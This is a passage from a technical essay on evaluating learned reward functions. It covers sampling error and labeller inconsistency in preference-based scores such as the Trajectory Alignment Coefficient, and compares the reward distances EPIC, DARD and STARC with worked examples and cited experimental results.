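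One of those grid worlds showed a different failure. It had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the reward model learned little about the outer room and sometimes accidentally gave a high score to a state in it, where a new agent could then settle. With a single neural network as the reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

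These experiments used simple tasks and labels computed from a formula, but they still show how a test score can be misleading. Comparisons held out from the original agent's data have the same gaps as the comparisons used for training, so a reward model can do well on them and still mislead an agent that is just starting to learn. The test set therefore also needs clips of agents at that early stage.

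Some later work trains new agents as part of the evaluation. Ma and colleagues speed up their search by letting each new agent learn partly from the stored experience of the best earlier agent. For the final evaluation, they train three agents from scratch without that experience.

### How many trajectories are enough

Muslimani and colleagues tested how well a small set of trajectories could replace a large one. They took 31 reward functions that people wrote for Hungry Thirsty in Booth and colleagues' study, and added 23 more, including rescaled versions. They computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of all 54 on 1,200 trajectories, then on smaller sets, and repeated this 50 times for each size. The correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, so, ignoring ties, about (1 + tau)/2 of the reward-function pairs have the same order on both sets.

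| Trajectories | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 89.8% |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 91.4% |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 96.5% |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 99.6% |

The 54 reward functions form 1,431 pairs, so a typical set of 12 trajectories reverses the order of about 120 pairs. Using 25 trajectories instead of 12 removes more than half of these reversals and makes a set with unusually many reversals much less likely.

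These figures are probably optimistic for real use. The comparisons used the number of steps without hunger in place of human judgment, so they included no hesitation or mistakes. The small and large sets were also sampled the same way, so a kind of behaviour missing from both would not lower the correlation. And the reward functions differed enormously in quality, which made them easier to tell apart than two versions of the same reward function that a designer might compare. Among those later used in the user study, agents trained on the worst averaged about 1 step without hunger and those trained on the best about 52.

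Twelve trajectories go a long way because a full ranking of them contains 66 pairs. If people judge separate pairs instead, each answer supplies only one. Suppose a reward function agrees with a person on a share a of all possible pairs. The share observed in n independent pairs has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

With 16 agreements in 20 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 0.09. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 58% to 92%, so the measured TAC of 0.6 could reflect a true value from about 0.17 to 0.84. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs, and narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way takes about 250 pairs. Even 20 agreements out of 20 are weak evidence of perfect agreement, since a reward function with a true agreement rate of 86% would match all 20 about once in 20 attempts. The standard error formula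 doesn't apply to the 66 pairs from a ranking of 12 trajectories, because each trajectory appears in 11 pairs and one odd trajectory can shift many answers.

Choosing between two candidates is harder still. Suppose they agree with each other on 16 of the 20 pairs, and on the other four the first matches the person three times and the second once. The first candidate's TAC is 0.2 higher, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because four coin tosses split three to one or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. The designer would learn more by asking only about pairs on which the candidates disagree. If each candidate were equally likely to match the person on those pairs, six answers would all favour the same one only about 3% of the time. However, pairs selected this way would be useful only for that choice and would give little information about how good either candidate is overall.

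### The ceiling that inconsistent labels set

Suppose each label matches the person's settled preference with probability q, and the mistakes are random. A reward function with a true accuracy of a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If there are no ties, the observed TAC is the true TAC multiplied by 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, even a perfect reward function reaches only 90% accuracy and a TAC of 0.8. One with a true accuracy of 80% has an observed accuracy of 74%. The better function still scores higher on average, but the gap between them is smaller, so it takes more comparisons to detect.

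Designers can't directly observe q, the probability that a labeller is right, but they can estimate it by having two people label the same pairs. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 82% therefore corresponds to a q of 0.9 and a ceiling of 90%, and agreement of 70% corresponds to a ceiling of about 82%.

Labellers may also disagree because they want different things. If 70% of passengers prefer a gentle ride and 30% a fast one, a single reward function can match at most 70% of their individual answers. A majority vote among three labellers reduces random mistakes, raising q from 0.9 to 0.97, but when tastes differ it only overrides the minority's preferences. A low agreement rate does not show whether labellers are making mistakes or want different things.

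Asking the same person twice separates the two cases better, because a change of answer can't come from a difference between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two data sets with ratings on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, a data set of rated chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 20% of the 683 cases where someone had rated two near-identical exchanges, the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

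In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The data set also has four pairs of prompts in which the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of answers to these pairs, the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

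That 7.9% is the closest of these figures to an error rate for comparisons, because someone can use a rating scale differently on another day without changing their mind about which of two items is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task, and that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about values, where people may have no opinion until asked.

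The more consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and dropping the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The formula for random mistakes does not cover this difference, because collecting more answers from the same people would not remove it. It is unclear which group is closer to the truth, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent without having thought harder. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

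### Answers that form a cycle

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient assumes transitive answers, but people do not always give them. For example, a passenger might prefer the faster of two rides unless the times are within a minute of each other, and otherwise prefer the smoother one. Ride A takes 10 minutes and is rough, B takes 10 minutes 50 seconds and is smoother, and C takes 11 minutes 40 seconds and is the smoothest. The passenger prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C.

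No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because returns are numbers and numbers have an order. At best, it can match two of the three answers, which gives a TAC of one third.

Random mistakes produce cycles as well. If the true order is A, B, C and each answer is right with probability q, a cycle appears when only the answer about A and C is wrong, or when only that answer is right. Together these have a probability of

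q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q),

which is 9% when q is 0.9. A designer who asks all three questions about many sets of three trajectories can therefore estimate the error rate without repeating a question. A cycle rate above 25%, which is what pure guessing would give, suggests that people are switching criteria as the passenger does.

Asking someone to sort the trajectories into a single list prevents cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but it also hides this evidence that their preferences are inconsistent. Sorting 12 trajectories takes about 30 comparisons, and the order of the remaining pairs is inferred by assuming that there are no cycles.

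### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

Even a careful and consistent person may answer a different question from the one the formula assumes. The usual model predicts choices from a clip's summed reward, or partial return, while the model that Knox et al. found more accurate uses the quality of the decisions. It measures that quality by the clip's regret, which for actions with certain results is

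regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With that difference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

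The two models can also predict opposite answers. Knox et al. describe a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, which stops just before impact, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The two models also differ in how they treat luck. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins scores well under partial return, but buying the ticket is a mistake under the regret model's version for uncertain outcomes, whether or not it wins. Knox et al. suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

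To compare the models, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination, losing 50 for hitting a sheep, and paying for each move. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model described the choices better, but neither model came close to predicting individual answers. Reward functions learned under either model produced good policies when there was a lot of data, but with little data the regret model did so more often.

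Under the partial-return reading, the TAC can also miss a change in the reward function that alters the best policy. Adding 2 to every reward in the robot example changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, so the best policy now avoids the goal for as long as possible. But with no discounting, clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so their order and the TAC stay the same. Only pairs of different lengths, such as a run that reaches the goal early and one that wanders, can reveal the change.

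The dispute matters less for chatbots than for robots, vehicles and other agents that act over many steps. A chatbot labeller usually sees a complete reply to a single prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the preference models largely coincide when there is only one decision.

### Changing how people answer

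Researchers usually try to make the preference model fit how people compare behaviour, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare behaviour the way the model assumes. They used the delivery game again, and taught every participant its true rewards so that they could check the participants' answers against those rewards.

In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. This worked, but it is only a proof of concept, because in practice nobody knows the true reward function. In the second, the researchers trained people to work out one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In a follow-up, they trained people in the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a new spaceship game. The last experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better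 immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule when the researchers applied it to the true rewards, first for the control group and then for the group they tried to influence.

| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
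| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People in the control groups knew the true reward function and had passed a comprehension test, yet adding up the true rewards predicted only 49% to 60% of their answers. A designer who scored the correct reward function on such clips would conclude that it was nearly worthless, because at 54% accuracy and without ties, its TAC would be 0.08.

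Training moved people towards partial return in both games, but towards regret only in the game they had trained in. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, since people in the regret group found it harder to concentrate in the new game. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a further test with random outcomes, a question written to favour a third model moved answers significantly towards regret instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

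Answers that fit the model better did not always yield better reward functions. In the delivery game, data from people trained on partial return produced comparatively poor reward functions, which the researchers attribute to partial return's insensitivity to a constant added to the reward. In the new game, training people on regret did not change the fit but still led to better reward functions.

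The groups were small, with nine or ten people in each except in the first experiment, after the researchers excluded many for poor comprehension or inattention. In the same-game training experiment they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The significance tests also treat each answer as independent, although each person gave dozens.

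A more basic objection is that such training may change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the training changes only how people turn their underlying reward function into a preference, not the function itself. They also consider whether the training only taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly. If it had, one group's answers should have fitted both models best, but in the main experiments each group's answers fitted its own target model best.

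That reply is convincing for a game with known rewards, but it can't be checked where the reward exists only in someone's head. The study also surveyed people on how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained on partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Many in the first group were apparently applying a rule they only half accepted, so their answers, though more predictable, may have been a worse record of what they wanted. Consistency checks would not catch this, because someone who follows an instruction faithfully gives the same answer every time. Training people towards regret is easier to defend, because it asks them to do more carefully what most already do.

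### Errors that training and test labels share

Random mistakes in the test labels lower the scores of all reward functions, but mistakes that the labellers share can put a worse reward function ahead of a better one. For example, a camera angle might make a robot's gripper appear to hold a cup when the gripper is only hovering in front of it, and fool every labeller on 10% of the pairs. A reward model trained on these labels learns to reward hovering. On new pairs labelled from the same camera, it agrees with every label and gets a TAC of 1, while a correct reward function disagrees on the misleading pairs and gets 0.8. More labels from that camera would repeat the mistake and make the wrong choice look more certain.

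When labellers all see the same misleading picture of the behaviour, their answers contain the same mistake. Testing the reward model on held-back answers can show whether it has memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal this mistake, because the held-back answers contain it too. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out the mistake either, since they were all misled in the same way.

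Finding such an error requires evidence from a source that could fail in a different way, such as a second camera, a force sensor, or a judge who knows how the episode ended.

In the racing system of Ma and colleagues, the same vision-language model picks the best agent in each round and supplies the comparisons that filter later reward functions, so an error in how the model judges driving would affect both steps. The researchers also raced the final agents and recorded their finishing positions, which do not depend on the model's judgement.

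## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Benchmarks come with a true reward function, so researchers who use them can avoid human comparisons and the mistakes in them. They can compare a candidate reward function with the true one directly, one transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) at a time. The result is a distance, which should be zero when the two functions reward the same behaviour and should grow as the behaviours they reward become more different.

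### Why subtraction misleads

The simplest distance subtracts one reward from the other on every transition, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this L2 distance can be too large or too small. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a function far from the original, although the best policy stays the same. A reward function that gives 0.001 for reaching a goal is only 0.002 away from one that deducts 0.001, but an agent trained on the second would avoid the goal.

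Comparing formulas can also mislead, because two learned reward functions can score as equally close to the true one and still lead to different results. Many reward functions in robotics are weighted sums of features, such as path length and smoothness, so researchers often check how close the learned weights are to the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examine the two usual checks, the mean squared error of the weights and the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. In their example, a user of a mobile robot cares equally about short paths and smooth ones, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate of the weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and another is 0.6 and 0.4. Both have a cosine of 0.98 and the same squared error. On the way to one destination, the route planned with the first estimate reduces the user's reward by 0.08, and the route planned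 with the second reduces it by 0.52. On the way to another destination, the first estimate leads to a loss of 0.17 and the second to no loss.

The weights affect the user only through the route the planner picks, which can change abruptly. A robot may pass an obstacle on the same side for a wide range of weights, then switch sides after a tiny change. The reward lost is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the difference in features between the two routes, and that difference can be arbitrarily large. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that no cosine below 1 limits the loss. The weights also depend on units. Measuring path length in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its weight by 1,000 and changes the angle without changing the reward function.

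Across three simulated robot tasks, the average correlation between the cosine and the share of the best possible reward that the robot collected was only 0.41 to 0.45, and in some cases the correlation was negative. The researchers drew the weights at random, so these figures may not hold for estimates already close to the truth. The reward collected in one instance of a task was also often a poor predictor of the reward in another, with average correlations of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 for the three tasks. Observing behaviour in one setting therefore cannot replace a better distance measure.

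### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares the rewards themselves after removing the differences that don't affect the best policy. It begins by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters are the given transition. The capitals S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula takes the reward for moving from s to s′, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving s and a constant.

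This cancels potential shaping, the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If shaping gives s a potential of 4, every reward for leaving s falls by 4, and so does their average, so subtracting the average undoes the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the constant removes what is left over.

Suppose a robot chooses at each step whether to be in the hall or the kitchen next. It earns a reward of 4 whenever it ends a step in the kitchen, and the discount factor is 0.5. A designer makes a shaped copy of this reward function, using a potential of 0 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen.

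| Transition | Original | Shaped copy | Standard version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| hall to kitchen | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| kitchen to kitchen | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the shaped copy, the average reward is 3 for leaving the hall, −1 for leaving the kitchen and 1 overall. The reward for moving from the hall to the kitchen therefore becomes 6 + 0.5 × (−1) − 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. In the original, all three averages are 2, and the reward for the same move becomes 4 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 2.

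The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard versions. This is 1 when one set of values is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they are exact opposites. The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts. Finally, the correlation becomes a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for reward functions with identical preferences, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for opposite ones. With all four transitions weighted equally, the shaped copy has a distance of 0 from the original, and tripling its rewards would not change that. A reward function that gives 4 for changing rooms has a distance of 0.71 from the original.

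Without the first step, the original and its shaped copy would have a correlation of 0.83 and a distance of 0.29. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which infers rewards from demonstrations, reports plain Pearson and rank correlations between the inferred and true rewards, so its scores can penalise a reward function for harmless shaping.

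EPIC can also detect differences that do not show up in the trained agent's behaviour. In a three-by-three grid world, Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions that have the same best path when the floor is dry and every move succeeds. One of them includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for that reward function takes a detour away from the edge, even though this lowers the reward by 1. The two would look equivalent in rollouts on a dry floor, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

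### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the true return lost by using the wrong reward function. Let R_A be the true reward function, R_B the candidate, and π_A and π_B their best policies. If G_A is the expected return under the true reward, then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the size of the true rewards. It appears because multiplying them all by ten multiplies any loss by ten. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is larger when the agent looks further ahead, since small errors in reward add up over many steps. K is larger when the coverage distribution underrepresents transitions that the two policies make. If a policy has a 50% chance of making some transition at a given step, and that transition makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 50.

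The limit goes to zero as the distance does, but in practice it is very loose. For rewards between −1 and 1, with a size of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and K = 10, the multiplier is 16 × 10 × 100 = 16,000. A distance of 0.01 therefore guarantees a regret of at most 160, when the largest possible regret is 200. The distance would have to be about 0.0001 for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, so it doesn't cover training failures.

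Unlike a test by training, it applies to environments nobody has tried, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the best policies would make there. A designer usually can't compute K, because that requires knowing the best policies. Gleave and colleagues advise covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones, because including those increases K for no benefit.

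### The maze experiment and the mirage

To test whether the distance predicts the results of training, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions in four ways, using data computed from the true reward. One method fitted reward labels directly and another used comparisons of trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a reward model learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's while the agent learns to imitate the expert. The researchers then trained new agents on each finished reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

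They computed the distances on data from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
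| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents trained on the two learned reward functions close to the true one performed well, while those trained on the two AIRL reward functions, which were far from it, performed badly. This held even when the wall had moved. The agents trained alongside the AIRL reward models had done well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the reward models by those agents would not have revealed the problem. McKinney and colleagues later found the same kind of failure when they trained new agents on finished reward models.

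The experiment tested only four learned reward functions, which fell into two widely separated groups. It is therefore stronger evidence that EPIC can separate good reward functions from bad ones than that it can rank the good ones. The reward function learned from comparisons was further from the true reward function than the one learned from labels, but it trained the better agent after the wall moved.

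The researchers built the last reward function in the table, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot, the mirage, where it gives more reward than the goal does. This spot is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go there.

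Mirage looked better than every learned reward function on random data and was indistinguishable from the true reward on expert data. But agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward function. The fault showed up only on the mixture of random and expert data, where the distance was 0.397, because the expert's moves often took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

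Mirage is consistent with the theorem, because an agent trained on it would go to the mirage, a place almost absent from the random and expert data. K would then be huge and the guarantee useless, though the designer would see only the small distance. Mirage is artificial, but a learned reward model could contain a similar error by accident, and training would lead the agent to it.

### Correlating whole episodes

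Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler distance, episode return correlation. It adds up the rewards along each trajectory under each reward function, correlates the two lists of returns, and converts the correlation to a distance with the same formula as EPIC. Of these distances, it is the most similar to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which also compares returns but uses only their order.

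The episode return distance uses the sizes of the returns, which the TAC discards. In the earlier driving example, the TAC was 0.67 whether the penalty for a crash was 1, 50 or 89. If the true penalty is 1,000, the episode return distance from the true reward is 0.44 for a penalty of 1, 0.08 for 50 and 0.05 for 89, so a designer would see the improvement.

But a distance of 0.08 is misleadingly small for a reward function that still ranks a trip with a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked. It is small because the certain crash in the example is so much worse than the other three items that it dominates the correlation. Unlike the TAC, which requires only people's preferences, the calculation also requires true returns as numbers, and few people could say whether a crash is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a trip is good.

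Both scores are vulnerable to shaping when trajectories start in different states. If shaping gives one starting state a very large potential under both reward functions, the returns depend almost entirely on where each episode began, so they correlate almost perfectly however else the reward functions differ. In a simple task with varying starts, the episode return distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.56, while EPIC correctly gave about zero. In PointMaze, the episode return distance also depended more on the data than EPIC did. It placed one AIRL reward function 22 times as far from the true reward function as the one learned from comparisons when the data came from random actions, but only about 1.5 times as far when the data came from an expert.

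Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the TAC to evaluate their learned reward functions even where the true reward is available, because training any policy in their environments is resource-intensive. They also argue that a ranking of many varied trajectories covers more than the behaviour of one trained agent.

### DARD: staying close to what can happen

EPIC's averages include transitions between randomly chosen states, many of which are physically impossible. For example, the average reward for leaving a room includes the reward for a robot jumping from there to the far end of the building. A hand-written formula usually gives a sensible reward for such a transition, but a neural network trained only on real movements may return almost any value.

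Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to fix this. It uses a model of the environment to choose states that the agent could reach:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The shaping still cancels, and the correlation and distance are computed as in EPIC. The last term can still include an impossible transition, because S″ follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. But both states are near the original transition, so the reward model is less likely to be badly wrong about them.

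Wulfe and colleagues hand-wrote a reward function that shows the difference between DARD and EPIC. It gives a shaped version of the true reward for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. In Reacher, a simulation in which a robot arm moves to a target, an agent trained on this function earned 83.4, compared with 82.4 for an agent trained on the true reward. On random data, the function's DARD distance from the true reward was 0 and its EPIC distance was 0.53.

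The learned reward functions are a more realistic test. In Reacher, an agent trained on a reward function learned from reward labels earned a return of 82.3, while an agent trained on one learned from comparisons earned only 32.8. On random data, EPIC wrongly placed the comparison-based function closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based one. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. However, those two DARD distances are close together for such a large difference in performance, so the gap between distances is a poor guide to the difference in return. DARD's order was also correct on expert data, and when the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model of the environment.

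DARD is less robust than EPIC to changes in the environment. EPIC includes impossible transitions partly because they can become possible in a new environment. DARD also works badly when all the transitions near a given state earn almost the same reward, as they do for a robot that takes very short steps and is rewarded based on its distance to a goal. The comparison then depends mainly on noise in the reward model.

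Missing data cause a related problem. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, repeatedly shaped the same reward function in an eight-state example and computed EPIC's standard version of one reward each time. The result was always the same when the data included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages based on the transitions in the data, and did better than EPIC and DARD when data were scarce.

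### STARC: a distance that tracks the worst case

Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to give guarantees in both directions. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps.

The first, canonicalising, replaces each reward function with a standard version, as EPIC does, but it also removes a second harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to the hall or the kitchen with equal probability. A reward of 4 for either outcome and a reward of 8 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall have the same average. The agent can't influence the outcome once it has acted, so it has no reason to behave differently. One way to remove both differences is

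c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a state that follows s after action a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. In the two-room example, the random policy is worth 4 in either room, and moving to the kitchen becomes 4 − 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The other transitions also match the earlier table, and the shaped copy gives the same values.

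The second step, normalising, divides the result by its overall size, which removes the effect of rescaling. The values −2, 2, −2 and 2 have an L2 norm of 4, so they become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The third step measures the distance between the two normalised versions. Subtracting them is no longer misleading because the earlier steps removed the differences that made it so. The shaped copy is at distance 0, and the reward for changing rooms is at distance 1.41, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

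Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two reward functions. Soundness means that there is a constant U such that, whenever the second reward function rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, so the loss is measured as a share of that gap. Unlike the EPIC theorem, this result covers every pair of policies, including those of an agent that never finishes learning.

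A distance is complete if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. That is, there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A further condition covers reward functions that rate all policies equally. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues argue that substantial improvements on STARC are unlikely. The constants can still matter a great deal in practice.

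They prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Soundness fails, for example, when two reward functions share enormous rewards on impossible transitions but have small, opposite rewards on the possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the enormous rewards dominate the correlation and the distance is close to zero, even though the two functions rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues' theorem remains true because its bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true rewards, which is also enormous, but this makes the bound useless for estimating the share of return lost.

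EPIC is not complete because it can give a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically. DARD isn't complete either, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a limit on regret for it.

Gleave and colleagues had already explained why EPIC has no lower limit on regret. If every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is zero whichever reward function is used. A distance that has to work in every environment therefore can't guarantee a lower limit. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance within one environment. It is the better choice when the environment will stay the same, while EPIC's broader comparison makes more sense when the environment may change.

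### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They correlated each distance with the regret of the best policies.

| Distance, using the L2 norm throughout | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight line accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret for EPIC and 73% for STARC. Details of the calculation can matter more than the choice between the two. Measuring size by the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one poor combination of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's standard version to 0.052. These correlations may also overstate how well the distances separate similar candidates, because random reward functions differ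 more than the candidates a designer would usually choose between.

In small environments, a computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly. In large ones, it has to estimate V and sample transitions. The second experiment shows how much error this can introduce. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward in Reacher with four others. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy, although its true distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward.

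The estimates are in the right order, which the researchers note is enough for ranking. They suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. But the estimate for the opposite reward, which should be 2, is too low. Noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. A candidate whose values are noisier to estimate could then rank below an equally good one, and a designer with only one candidate could not tell whether a distance of 0.90 came from a fault in the reward or from estimation error.

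Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V defeats the purpose, because it can take as much computation as training a policy. Evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, but in a large environment it still requires training a neural network.

### When there is no true reward

The main objection to all these distances is that they need a true reward function, and a designer who had one would use it for training. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances when data with true rewards are available. Gleave and colleagues accept that true rewards are rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest two ways around this problem.

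One is to build a proxy, a stand-in reward function learned from a large set of human data. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one reward function to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, then

D(candidate, true) ≤ D(candidate, proxy) + ε

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two candidates are 0.10 and 0.17 from the proxy. The first is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward, and the second is between 0.12 and 0.22. These ranges overlap, so the designer can't be sure which candidate is better. To be sure, the candidates' distances from the proxy would have to differ by more than 2ε, which is 0.10 here. Knowing ε also requires measuring the proxy against the true reward at least once. A benchmark's creators can do that if the true reward can be computed, even if it takes a lot of computation, but they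 have to guess ε if the true reward exists only in people's heads.

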